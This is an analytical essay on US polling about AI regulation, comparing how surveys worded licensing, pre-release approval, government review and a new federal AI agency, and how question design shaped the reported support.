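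People who want restrictions on building AI do not always support licensing. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports another Future of Life Institute survey, from 2025, in which 30% of adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% thought developers should do so only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. (Transformer is a newsletter about AI policy, and it discloses that the institute donates to its publisher.) Together these groups make up 64% of adults, but only the second took a position that resembles licensing, since the first would presumably oppose granting any license.

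Restrictions on building models also lose much of their appeal when a milder rule is available, as AIPI found when it asked voters to choose between a temporary ban and mandatory standards. A license to train would be stricter than the standards and looser than the ban, and how voters would rank it against those two is unknown.

Even the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is careless about the difference between rules for building a model and requirements for the finished model. In its summary of the June poll, AIPI reports that voters want the most powerful systems "built only if they can be shut down." This was based partly on the 86% who agreed that such systems should have a guaranteed "off switch." An off switch is a feature of the product, and a developer could include one in a model trained without anyone's permission.

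### Approval before release

Pollsters have more often asked about approval before release, usually through an "oversight board." In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute presented four approaches to 1,481 voters. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures under which developers could release new models only after a government oversight board certified that they had accounted for extreme risks.

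Respondents must have been able to endorse more than one of the four approaches, although AIPI says the question "forced voters to choose." AIPI reports that 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Added to the 80%, that makes 104% before counting the other two approaches. The 80% is therefore closer to an approval rating than to a first choice. The poll's margin of error of ±5.0 points for 1,481 people also implies a design effect of about 3.9, so the sample is only about as precise as a random sample of 384.

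The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked a cleaner version of the question in January 2025, when it offered 1,228 people two approaches at a time. Under the "safety mandates" described in *AIPI Toplines*, companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards, and "could only release the model once a government oversight board certifies" that they had dealt with extreme risks such as bioweapons. Respondents preferred these mandates, which include actual pre-release approval, to no regulation by 73% to 7%, with 20% unsure.

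This question also combined safety standards and a board in one proposal. Someone who wanted the standards but not the board had to accept both, choose no rules at all or say they weren't sure. AIPI conducted the poll for the newsletter Transformer, whose article *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* described both parts of the proposal but also referred to support for "a pre-deployment approval regime," as if people had judged that separately. The article was even less precise about the ban, saying that the public would rather halt AI development entirely than let it go unchecked. In the poll, 48% chose a ban over no regulation, and the ban applied only to systems larger than those that existed.

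AIPI asked a very similar set of questions in June 2026 without the board, which allows a rough comparison of how much the board mattered. Under the option AIPI now called "regulatory guardrails," companies would again have to adopt safety measures and security standards, but nobody would have to certify anything before release.

| Choice | January 2025, with a certifying board | June 2026, without one |
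|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 73% to 7% | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 58% to 20% | 66% to 21% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 48% to 18% | 63% to 17% |

Support for standards without the board was five points higher against no regulation and eight points higher against a ban, but fewer people were unsure in 2026. Among those who picked a side, standards beat no regulation by 91% to 9% both times, and their share against a ban went from 74% to 76%. Support for the ban also rose by 15 points in the bottom row of the table, where the board played no part in the choice in either year. Something other than the board was evidently moving the answers, perhaps the news or the change from a general sample to likely voters.

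So the board seems to have reduced support for AIPI's proposal very little. People may be happy with government certification, or they may have barely noticed the board because they would have accepted almost any safety rule over no regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) fits the second explanation fairly well. In states with competitive Senate races, 81% preferred guardrails to no regulation and 6% preferred no regulation, an even more lopsided result than for a board with a veto.

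In the University of Maryland's 2024 survey, 81% of respondents recommended government tests for AI programs that make decisions about people. This is probably the best evidence that Americans accept a government veto over an AI product, because respondents were told plainly what would happen to a program that failed. However, the survey covered only that type of program, and respondents may feel differently about a veto over a general-purpose chatbot they use every day.

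### Required review and testing

Two of AIPI's June 2026 questions are often mistaken for questions about government approval. In one, 65% preferred requiring developers to submit their most advanced models "for government safety review" before release, and 22% preferred voluntary review. AIPI didn't tell respondents what would happen if the review found problems. Under the proposal as written, a company could submit a dangerous model for review and then release it anyway.

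The other comes closer to a veto. Respondents first read that some officials want a safety review similar to the one for new drugs. 68% then chose "a formal review process" before models "can be widely released," while 20% chose to rely mostly on companies' own tests. The option doesn't mention rejecting a model, though respondents who know that the government can reject a drug might have assumed it. Both results are good evidence that most voters want the review to be compulsory, which goes beyond the voluntary program that President Trump set up that month.

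Support is even higher when the question doesn't specify government approval. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), an announcement from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports that 79% of voters want AI companies to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. The survey covered 1,700 registered voters, according to the group's *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025). The announcement doesn't specify who would evaluate the proof, so supporters of licensing and supporters of self-certification could both say yes.

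Two Ipsos polls taken three months apart give the clearest evidence that support for one kind of control is a poor stand-in for support for another, and that these percentages don't measure how strict people want the government to be. In April 2023, 74% supported compulsory licenses or certifications. In July, after leading AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House, Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) found that 77% supported companies voluntarily committing to internal and external security testing. According to AI Impacts, 71% in the July poll also agreed that Congress should turn the promises into law, although only 48% trusted the companies to keep them.

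Support for "oversight" is even vaguer. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 adults that researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, conducted in March and April 2025. When asked how important it is that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% chose at least 6 out of 10, and nearly half chose 10. The paper describes several licensing schemes, including one in which only licensed organizations could operate the most powerful models, but the researchers deliberately left regulators' powers out of the survey. The question also gave a nonprofit, which couldn't revoke a license, as an example of a responsible entity.

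Surveys abroad have the same limitation. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), a British government body, commissioned a poll in nine countries, including the United States. In Britain, 76% agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, while 62% supported evaluation by a government-backed safety institute. In Japan the figures were 59% and 51%. The two questions used different wording, so the gaps may not mean much, but AIPI's 2026 results also gave some sign that people support testing more than they support having the government do it. If so, polls about testing could overstate support for licensing, which usually requires government approval.

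Setting the operative words beside the power they would give the government makes these differences easier to see.

| Operative words | Poll | What the government could refuse | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" | Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Any superintelligence project, until the ban lifts | 69% to 9% |
| "must require a license," plus evaluations and audits | AIPI, July 2023 | A company's right to "produce" advanced models | 64% to 13% |
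| "obtain licenses or certifications" | Ipsos, April 2023 | Unclear, and perhaps nothing | 74% to 12% |
| "once a government oversight board certifies," plus standards | AIPI, January 2025 | The release of a model | 73% to 7% for no regulation |
| "a formal review process," with drugs as the comparison | AIPI, June 2026 | Unstated, though the comparison implies a veto | 68% to 20% for a light touch |
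| "required to submit them for government safety review" | AIPI, June 2026 | Unstated | 65% to 22% for voluntary review |

Support neither rises nor falls steadily as the controls get stricter. The polls' formats and the alternatives they offered differ too much for the percentages to form a ranking, so 73% support for a certifying board and 65% for a compulsory review don't show that Americans prefer the board. No poll in the table made respondents choose between a license and compulsory testing, the choice on which most of the actual bills differ.

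### Comparisons with medicines and aircraft

Comparing AI with medicine shows respondents a familiar approval process, and it may also raise support for AI regulation because people view drug safety favorably. Polls from 2023 allow a rough test of this effect. AI Impacts lists three that asked about regulating AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found 70% support and 21% opposition. Monmouth University found 55% support and 41% opposition, and the polling firm Public First found that 50% thought a new FDA-like agency was a good idea and 23% a bad one. Two other polls that year asked about a federal AI agency without mentioning the FDA. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found 62% support and 27% opposition, and AIPI found 56% support and 14% opposition.

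Among people with an opinion, support was between 57% and 77% when the question included the FDA comparison and between 70% and 80% when it didn't. If the comparison were strongly persuasive, the first range should have been higher. Monmouth's result lowers that range, and Monmouth interviewed people by phone, where respondents less often say they don't know. The comparison could still have raised support slightly, but these polls differ in too many other ways to detect a small effect.

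AIPI's June 2026 survey suggests the same. Formal review got 68% support when the question included the drug comparison, and a similar proposal that compared AI only with "other products that could affect public safety" got 65%. The two questions had different formats, so the drug comparison may not explain any of the three-point difference.

One survey suggests that people don't take comparisons with other industries very literally. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, who rated several approaches to developing advanced AI. "Heavily regulated development" had the most support, followed by "regulation like pharmaceuticals" and then "regulation like software", though men liked the software approach best. The second and third choices ranked next to each other even though drug companies need government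 approval before selling a new medicine and software companies routinely release products without it.

Some respondents supported opposite approaches. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, the group's most popular approach, so some must have supported both. The group was probably small, but its members should have understood the questions better than most respondents. Their contradictory answers make it hard to treat general support for drug-style regulation as considered support for pre-release approval.

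According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), adults prefer "oversight akin to pharmaceuticals" to industry self-regulation. That may well be true, but the summary omits the popularity of regulating AI like software, which many readers would consider the more interesting finding.

These polls rarely mention aircraft. AIPI cited aviation safety and nuclear technology in a June 2026 question about shared international standards, which 55% supported and 26% opposed. That was the lowest support for any of the survey's support-or-oppose proposals. However, respondents had also read that China might continue without restrictions, and AIPI didn't ask anyone the same question without the comparison to aviation and nuclear technology.

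### What a test of the word "license" would take

A split-sample experiment would settle much of this. Half the respondents would get a question about a "license," and the other half would get the same question with "government approval" or "registration" instead. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for AI developers.

Polls about pausing AI development give some idea of how much wording could affect support for licensing. In April 2023, YouGov found 69% support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development after respondents read a message in its favor. A follow-up with modified questions found 58%. Rethink Priorities gave people messages from both sides and found 51% support for a pause on AI research. AI Impacts lists all three polls, which came within two weeks of each other. The samples weren't identical, but an 18-point range is large enough to turn a comfortable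 majority for licensing into a narrow one.

An experiment on the word needs a fairly large sample. If *m* people answer each version, the design effect is *D* and the share in favor is *p*, the margin of error for the difference between the two versions is:

1.96 × √(2 × *D* × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*)

In a poll like AIPI's in June 2026, with about 500 people in each half, a design effect of 1.85 and support near 70%, the gap between "license" and "registration" would have to be almost eight points before it was unlikely to be chance. AIPI's February 2026 survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states was large enough to detect a gap of about four points, but it asked again whether people preferred guardrails or no regulation instead of comparing the two terms.

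## Support for a new federal AI agency

Pollsters have asked about a federal AI agency more often than about licenses for AI developers, and every national poll has found more support than opposition. The AI Policy Institute found 56% support in the summer of 2023, and the University of Maryland found 80% in February 2026. Most of that 24-point difference probably comes from how the polls were done rather than from changes in opinion, because the two organizations asked different people different questions with different answer choices.

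### The polls since 2023

The earliest result seems to come from the Monmouth University Poll (2023). In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, interviewers telephoned 805 randomly chosen adults and asked whether they favored a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs and medical devices. Just over half did. Most respondents had probably given the idea little thought, since four in ten had not heard of ChatGPT or anything like it.

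In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) about creating a federal AI agency. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported 56% support and 14% opposition, and The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* adds that 30% were unsure. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* gives only the ratio of support to opposition, as "more than 3:1," which omits the unsure voters and understates the actual 4:1 result.

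Seven weeks later, the survey firm SSRS asked 1,006 adults a very similar question for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023). The sponsor plainly wants to curb the big technology companies, but SSRS asked about the agency before asking anything about those companies.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked registered voters about a new federal AI agency in February 2024. It asked adults a shorter version in February 2026, and the full text of that survey is in its *National Common Ground Surveys* (2026). In May and June it repeated the shorter version in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. The latest national poll on an AI agency seems to be the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll that MediaPost reported on October 2, 2026.

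| Date | Pollster | Respondents | Proposal | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Monmouth | 805 adults | "a federal agency" regulating AI use as the FDA regulates drugs | 55% | 41% | 4%, volunteered |
| July 2023 | AIPI, by YouGov | 1,001 voters | A federal agency regulating AI use | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| September 2023 | Vanderbilt, by SSRS | 1,006 adults | "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence" | 62% | 38% | Not offered |
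| February 2024 | Maryland (Kull and colleagues) | 3,610 registered voters | A new agency with four jobs, after a briefing and arguments | 74% | About 26% | Almost none |
| February 2026 | Maryland (Program for Public Consultation) | About 2,000 adults | "a new federal agency dedicated to artificial intelligence," with four jobs | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| May–June 2026 | Maryland (Program for Public Consultation) | 19,564 adults in 39 states and districts | Same as February 2026 | 75% to 83% | – | – |
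| Reported October 2026 | Harvard CAPS/Harris (MediaPost) | Voters | A bipartisan government agency regulating AI | 74% | – | – |

Wording without quotation marks is a paraphrase, and a dash marks a figure missing from the published summary.

Only the Maryland questions are clearly about a new agency. Monmouth and Vanderbilt asked about "a federal agency," and so did AIPI, judging by the press accounts. Someone who wanted the Federal Trade Commission to regulate AI could have said yes to all three. This broader wording should have made the 2023 proposals easier to support than Maryland's, yet they got less support.

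### Why the table doesn't show a trend

Any two organizations in the table differ in the question they asked, the kind of people they surveyed, or how they ran the survey. Maryland is the only one that asked more than once, and it rewrote its question between 2024 and 2026. It repeated the 2026 question exactly, but only four months later and in different places.

Some polls have tracked support for AI regulation in general over time. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points from December 2025. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026) two surveys of mostly the same people, the share who thought the government had done too little rose by three points. Public demand for regulation may well have grown by a few points in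 2026, mostly after Maryland's February survey. Neither organization asked about an agency. Repeating Monmouth's or Vanderbilt's question word for word would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether support for one has grown.

### What happens to the people who are unsure

Almost a third of the voters AIPI polled were unsure about an agency. Without them, support is 56 ÷ (56 + 14), or 80%, the same share Maryland found in 2026, when almost everyone took a side. On this reading, opinion hasn't changed since 2023, and the whole rise in support comes from the answer options.

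The calculation assumes that the unsure voters, if forced to choose, would have split four to one in favor like everyone else, but they might not have. If a fraction *k* of them had picked "support," AIPI's result without a "not sure" option would have been 56 + 30*k* percent.

| Unsure voters who would pick "support" | AIPI's result with no "not sure" option |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| One in five | 62% |
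| Half | 71% |
| Four in five | 80% |
| All | 86% |

Vanderbilt's poll is the best check on which row is right, because SSRS, which conducted it, asked almost the same question that September and offered only "support" and "oppose." Support was six points higher than in AIPI's poll, and opposition was 24 points higher. If the two samples were alike, only 20% of the unsure voters leaned toward an agency and the rest leaned against it. Accounting only for sampling error, the true share could be from about 4% to 36%, still far below the 80% that the simple calculation requires.

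Vanderbilt surveyed adults and AIPI surveyed voters, so the samples weren't quite alike. But Monmouth's poll, which didn't offer "don't know" as an answer though people could volunteer it, found 41% opposed to an agency, close to Vanderbilt's 38%. In 2023, many people with no firm view of an AI agency seem to have been mildly against one and to have chosen "not sure" when it was offered.

Many voters were unsure throughout the survey. Nearly a quarter also took neither side on each of two other AIPI questions, one about its licensing package and one about proving safety before release. Opposition to an agency was barely higher than opposition to those proposals. The agency had less support mainly because more people had no opinion of it, which fits Annenberg's finding that people can want regulation without having a view on who should regulate.

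The answer options therefore explain part of the rise from 56% to 80%, but probably not all of it. Without a "not sure" option, AIPI would likely have found support in the low 60s, as Vanderbilt did. Neither Vanderbilt's poll nor Maryland's 2026 survey offered that option, yet support was 18 points higher in Maryland's. It was already 12 points higher in Maryland's February 2024 survey, only five months after Vanderbilt's poll. Opinion could have moved that far in five months, but more likely something in Maryland's questions or samples produces higher numbers. The six-point rise between Maryland's 2024 and 2026 surveys is more likely to reflect a real change in opinion.

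### Maryland's two surveys compared

The gain from 74% to 80% can't be due to the answer options, because very few people declined to choose even in 2024. Refusals and "don't know" answers together came to half a percent or less on the tests, audits and deepfake rules in the questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2024). The gain is also unlikely to be due to random sampling, since the program's margins imply that chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3.4 points. But the program made many changes between the two surveys.

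| | February 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Registered voters | Adults |
| Opt-in panels | Precision Sample and its partners | Several, including Cint, Dynata and Prodege |
| Introduction to AI | Long briefing on benefits and risks | A couple of sentences |
| Arguments for and against an agency | Yes | No |
| Existing bodies | Respondents read that various agencies already deal with AI in their own fields | Not mentioned |
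| Best practices | Based on input from experts, industry leaders and others | No mention of who has input |
| Rules to enforce | Those already adopted | "regulations" |

The 2026 questionnaire confirms that the new survey was an ordinary support-or-oppose poll. Respondents reached the question about the agency after dozens of questions on drug prices, immigration, taxes and other subjects, and right after four other proposals for regulating AI. The questionnaire also largely explains the survey's wide margin of error. The program put each block of questions to a random four-fifths of the sample, or about 2,000 people. For a group that size, a margin of ±2.9 points implies a design effect of about 1.75, which is not unusual.

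The agency's six-point gain in support was at least twice the size of any change for the program's other AI proposals, so its cause was probably specific to the agency. If the new population, the new panels or the missing briefing had made people more supportive of AI regulation in general, the other proposals should have gained support too, but only labels for deepfakes did, rising from 83% to 86%. Support for government tests fell by three points, and support for audits fell from 77% to 74%. Support also fell from 84% to 82% for a ban on deepfakes in campaign ads and from 81% to 79% for a treaty against autonomous weapons. Support for a treaty on large-scale AI stayed at 77%.

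Support may have risen because the line about existing agencies was missing. Reading that other agencies already work on AI could make a new one seem unnecessary, but it could just as easily make the current arrangement seem disorganized, so this is a guess. The loss of the opposing arguments, which most respondents had found convincing in 2024, is a less likely cause, because the program also dropped the arguments against government tests and support for tests fell.

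Support in the Maryland surveys also varies from year to year without any clear cause. In 2025 the program surveyed people about some of the same proposals, again with arguments on both sides. The University of Maryland reported 74% support for the autonomous weapons treaty, seven points below the 2024 figure and five below the 2026 one. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reported 80% support for the campaign deepfake ban that year, also lower than before or after. Americans are unlikely to have turned against a weapons treaty in 2025 and then changed their minds back, so the six-point rise in support for an agency, which was measured only twice, may not reflect a real change in opinion either.

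#### How strong is 80%?

Support of 80% was ordinary in the February 2026 survey. The same share favored letting people buy into Medicare at 55, a government-run health insurance option open to everyone, and a tax on wealth above $50 million. All three ideas have been around for years, but Congress has not passed them. High numbers are normal in this questionnaire because the program chose proposals that did well with both parties and gave people no easy way to say they were unsure. Still, respondents did not simply agree with everything. Only 49% favored opening wildlife preserves to oil and gas drilling, and 56% favored a tiny tax on buying stocks and bonds.

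The 2024 survey also asked respondents to score how acceptable each proposal was, which gives some idea of how much of the support in a two-answer question can be lukewarm. About 81% favored government tests, but only 71% scored them above 5, the mark for "just tolerable," so at least ten points of the support came from people who found the tests just tolerable at best. The same comparison gives at least eight points for audits and nine for making companies disclose how they trained their AI. If the agency's 74% support included a similar share, about 65% of voters found the idea more than just tolerable.

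#### The state and district surveys

Support was at least 75% in all 39 of the competitive states and districts surveyed by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, so the national figure is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. But the program used the same kind of opt-in panels and the same wording throughout, so any bias from those would appear in all 39 results. The results also can't be treated as a second national poll, because the program chose the places for being competitive.

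A candidate can also learn very little from these figures about how one district differs from another. Some districts had only about 400 respondents. If support were 79% everywhere, a random sample of 400 would have a standard error of about two points, and the highest and lowest of 28 such samples would typically be about eight points apart, which matches the actual range of 75% to 83%. An agency may be more popular in some districts than in others, but chance alone could account for the entire spread.

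### What the agency would do

Maryland's survey described an agency with four jobs: monitoring, best practices, policy recommendations and the enforcement of regulations. Only enforcement involves compulsion, and most people would find the other three hard to object to. Respondents gave one answer to the whole list, as in AIPI's question about its licensing package. The Monmouth, AIPI and Vanderbilt polls named only one job, regulating AI, and all three found less support.

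Vanderbilt's survey offers better evidence that support depends on what the agency would do, because it comes from one set of respondents. In that survey, 62% supported a federal agency to regulate AI, and 77% supported a dedicated team of government experts who would help agencies use AI and advise them on applying existing laws to it. The team would be a different kind of body, not a weaker regulator, and respondents read that it could improve public services, which may have raised support for it. Still, the 15-point difference suggests that a fair number of people who don't want a federal AI regulator would accept a federal AI adviser.

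Polls from 2023 by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute suggest that more people also form an opinion about a new agency when it has a specific job. *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 64% of voters in a September YouGov poll supported the government creating an organization to audit AI. In July, 56% had supported a regulatory agency. Opposition was 14% both times, while the unsure share fell from 30% to 22%, possibly because auditing is easier to picture than regulating. Among voters with an opinion, support was nearly the same, at 82% for the auditor and 80% for the regulator.

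Monmouth described the agency with perhaps the strongest power, since the FDA can keep a product off the market, and found the lowest support of any poll in the table. This might mean that people become warier as an agency's powers grow. It might also reflect the poll's date, January 2023, which was before most of the public debate about AI regulation. No pollster seems to have asked about the same agency with and without the power to enforce rules or issue licenses. The 80% is therefore weak evidence of support for an agency that could refuse to let a company release a model.

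### The word "bipartisan"

The Harris figure may be higher partly because "bipartisan" sounds appealing, but the word can also describe an agency's structure, since Congress can reserve commission seats for members of both parties.

Some evidence suggests that people care about how an agency is structured. In February 2026, Maryland told respondents that independent agencies are generally run by commissions "made up of members of both parties." It then asked who should be able to end the agencies' independence. 62% said only Congress, while 38% wanted presidents to have that power too. Respondents were thinking of bodies like the Federal Reserve, and the description also stressed independence from the president, so the result doesn't isolate the appeal of bipartisanship. Still, it suggests that a bipartisan AI commission could attract some people who would distrust an agency under the president's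 control.

The Harris figure is six points lower than Maryland's, whereas one might expect it to be higher if the word had a large effect. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because Maryland's list of jobs and its lack of a "not sure" option could have raised its figure by more than the word raised Harris's. A split-sample experiment with and without the word would show whether it has an effect.

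### A state commission in Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Boston broadcaster GBH reported that three-quarters of Massachusetts voters favored regulations that would create a state commission to help regulate AI companies. The MassINC Polling Group had asked about a whole bill, which would also make major AI developers write safety frameworks, among other things, so the result doesn't measure support for the commission alone.

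In the same poll, 75% of respondents supported the bill as a whole, but the commission on its own could have much less support. Respondents also considered nine separate regulatory steps, including a 24-hour deadline for reporting urgent safety problems, protection for employees who report them, and fines of up to $1 million per violation. Support for the nine steps averaged 56%, 19 points lower than support for the bill. Voters may like the general purpose of a bill more than its details, or MassINC may have presented the list in a way that lowered support.

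The result wouldn't carry over to the country even if the question had been only about a commission, because Massachusetts is heavily Democratic and Anthropic sponsored the poll while it was encouraging states to pass AI safety laws. The commission's role would also be fairly mild. It would consider questions such as whether to hire outside auditors to check that developers follow their safety protocols. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told GBH that a government official should be able to block unsafe behavior, and that none of the state bills yet gave an official that power.

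## A new agency compared with existing agencies and other overseers

Support-or-oppose questions can't identify people who favor a new AI agency but think the Federal Trade Commission or the Commerce Department would do the job better. The state and district surveys in the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026) describe the proposed agency and offer two answers, "favor" and "oppose." A respondent who preferred existing regulators had to decide whether a new agency would be better than nothing, and may well have said yes. So even 80% support could come from a public that would choose existing bodies if offered the choice. AIPI's temporary ban similarly lost most of its supporters when respondents could choose mandatory standards instead.

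Very few polls, if any, offer both a new agency and existing ones as answers. Sargent and colleagues at RAND note that some proposals call for a federal AI agency and others for wider mandates for existing regulators, but their survey covers both with one answer, "the U.S. Government." A useful question would offer a new agency, more power for existing agencies, no new oversight and "not sure." It would also describe the new and existing agencies as having the same powers, since people might otherwise choose whichever sounded stronger.

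### How voters rated the arguments in 2024

The University of Maryland's 2024 survey comes closest to a direct test. After being reminded that existing agencies already deal with AI in their own fields, voters rated two arguments for having a single agency instead and two against.

| Argument | Very convincing | Somewhat convincing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: one AI program can affect many areas, and problems fall through the cracks between agencies | 42% | 43% | 85% |
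| Against: existing agencies already cover every use of AI, so a new one would duplicate their work and over-regulate | 20% | 31% | 51% |
| For: a single agency would help the United States lead on global standards | 37% | 43% | 80% |
| Against: special interests could more easily lobby one agency and shape its rules | 22% | 39% | 61% |

After considering these arguments, 74% of respondents favored the agency and 26% opposed it. Many supporters must therefore have found an objection convincing. Even if every opponent found the lobbying argument convincing, at least 35% of the sample found it convincing and still favored the agency, which is more than half of the people it convinced. For the duplication argument, the minimum is 25% of the sample, or about half of the people it convinced.

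One explanation is that people weighed the arguments and found the case for the agency stronger. About twice as many called the supporting arguments "very convincing" as the opposing ones. But the ratings also show how easily people agree with whatever they have just read. The lobbying argument ends with the claim that AI regulation is better divided between various agencies, while the one about global standards includes a warning against splitting it between dozens of them. At least 41% found both convincing. Both arguments could be right, since a single agency could have more influence abroad and also be easier to lobby. But we can't tell from a "convincing" rating which arrangement someone prefers.

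Comparing the objections with each other is more informative, because the tendency to agree should affect all of them. The Program for Public Consultation tested 17 opposing arguments across its nine AI proposals. The two most convincing were that the government shouldn't be able to search a company's AI programs without going to a judge (68%) and that federal bureaucrats could build their own bias into tests (66%). The lobbying argument ranked third and the duplication argument twelfth. Voters seem to worry more about abuse of a regulator's power than about waste. If so, defenders of existing agencies would do better to argue that dividing power makes it harder to abuse than to complain about bureaucracy.

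The 51% is also a poor estimate of how many people prefer existing agencies. The duplication argument combined several claims, including that a new agency would stifle innovation, so someone who wanted less regulation from any agency could have found it convincing. The final question also gave respondents no option to put existing agencies in charge.

Some results suggest that the new agency was not what people wanted most. It was the second least popular of the nine proposals, ahead only of making companies disclose how they trained their AI. Government tests had 81% support, so at least 7% of voters wanted the tests but not the agency. Only 67% scored the agency above "just tolerable," so at least another 7% supported it but scored it no higher than that. These lukewarm supporters would probably be the most likely to switch if a pollster offered them the option of giving an existing agency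 more power.

### Making an existing office permanent

Pollsters have asked about at least one existing body without comparing it to alternatives. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether Congress should pass a law authorizing CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Support was 64%, with 17% opposed and 20% unsure.

Among voters with an opinion, the 64% support for making CAISI permanent becomes 79%, practically the same as the 80% AIPI found for a federal AI agency in 2023. These figures don't show which idea voters prefer, because the polls are three years apart and a voter could easily support both. The CAISI question also described the office's work at some length and included a warning that a future administration could "eliminate or weaken it," which gives people a reason to protect it. The proposal would only make the office permanent. AIPI didn't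 ask whether CAISI should be able to block a model, so the 64% doesn't measure support for turning it into a regulator.

### Government, industry or the states

Most people prefer government oversight of AI safety to self-regulation by AI companies. AIPI found that 62% wanted the federal government to set safety standards and check whether companies met them, while 24% wanted the companies to do both themselves. AIPI didn't specify which part of the government would be responsible, so the result is consistent with support for either a new agency or an existing one.

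*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 61% of registered voters wanted some part of government to oversee AI, almost exactly AIPI's figure. That total combines the 26% who chose state governments, the 24% who chose Congress and the 11% who chose the president. The tech industry was the top single answer, at 28%, but only because people who wanted government oversight had three answers to choose from. About one in ten didn't want AI regulated at all. The agreement between the polls is reassuring because Fox, unlike AIPI, drew its sample at random.

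Balara reports no option for a federal agency, new or existing. Someone who wanted one had to choose Congress, which would create it, the president, who might control it, or something else. The missing option also affects the comparison between federal and state oversight. Congress and the president together got 35%, nine points more than state governments. Among people who chose either level, 57% chose federal. The equivalent share was 78% in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring 2026 survey, in which 52% favored a federal lead and a third were unsure.

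People may prefer "the federal government" to Congress or the president. Or many of the people who told Annenberg they weren't sure might have chosen the states in a poll like Fox's, where nearly everyone gave an answer. Either way, the federal lead over the states is less secure than it looks from Annenberg's figures alone.

The RAND survey is another sign that many people have no settled view. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, and the most common answer was "none of the above." Multinational partnerships and public-private partnerships came next, ahead of private firms and the US government. In their abstract, the researchers call the two partnerships the preferred forms of governance without mentioning that "none of the above" ranked higher. The question also covered running AI systems, not just overseeing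 them, and a person could reasonably want the government to regulate a powerful model but not operate it.

People often support several overseers at once if a pollster lets them. In research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness in technology, Gallup found majority support for government regulation, shared rules among companies, testing by independent experts and cooperation with other countries. An agency could work with all of these, so support for any one of them is not evidence of opposition to an agency.

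### Whom people trust

Far fewer people trust the government to regulate AI than want it to do so. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, interviewed 2,036 people in August and September 2025 for *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025). The detailed results show that 35% of the public trusts elected officials in Washington to govern AI. Somewhat more trust federal agencies, which are the better comparison for a new regulator. The executive summary describes the 35% as trust in the federal government.

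| Whom people trust on AI guardrails | Trust |
|---|---|
| Independent experts, including those from public interest groups | 56% |
| Independent organizations | 54% |
| Nonprofit organizations | 51% |
| Technology companies developing AI | 50% |
| State government agencies | 44% |
| Federal government agencies | 42% |
| Elected officials in Washington | 35% |

Fathom claims that Americans trust independent experts "far more than government or industry," but the lead is 14 points over federal agencies and only six over technology companies. Fathom also describes the experts in flattering terms, such as "independent" and "public interest," that would raise trust in almost anyone. Fathom's *AI Governance*, a later report, again puts independent experts and nonprofits ahead of companies and government. These results are decent evidence that people want experts involved, but experts can't issue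 a license or fine a company unless the law gives them that power. Either a new agency or an existing one could hire or accredit them.

The wording of the question makes a large difference to trust in industry. In AIPI's 2023 poll, as Axios reported, 82% of voters didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI, so at most 18% did. Fathom found that 50% trusted technology companies. People may have come to trust the industry more in the two years between the polls, but they probably also react differently to "executives" than to "companies," and trusting a company to build in some guardrails is very different from trusting its executives to write the rules.

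Other polls found even less confidence in the government than Fathom's did. Fox News' *Lawmakers debate AI regulation in Trump’s spending bill* reports that in June 2025, 38% of registered voters were confident the government could properly regulate AI and 62% were not. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, commissioned a poll of 1,800 people in December 2025. Its *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) shows that 36% trusted the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public and 55% did not. Respondents had just answered questions about the administration's closeness to Big Tech, which may have lowered trust, although the result was close to Fox's.

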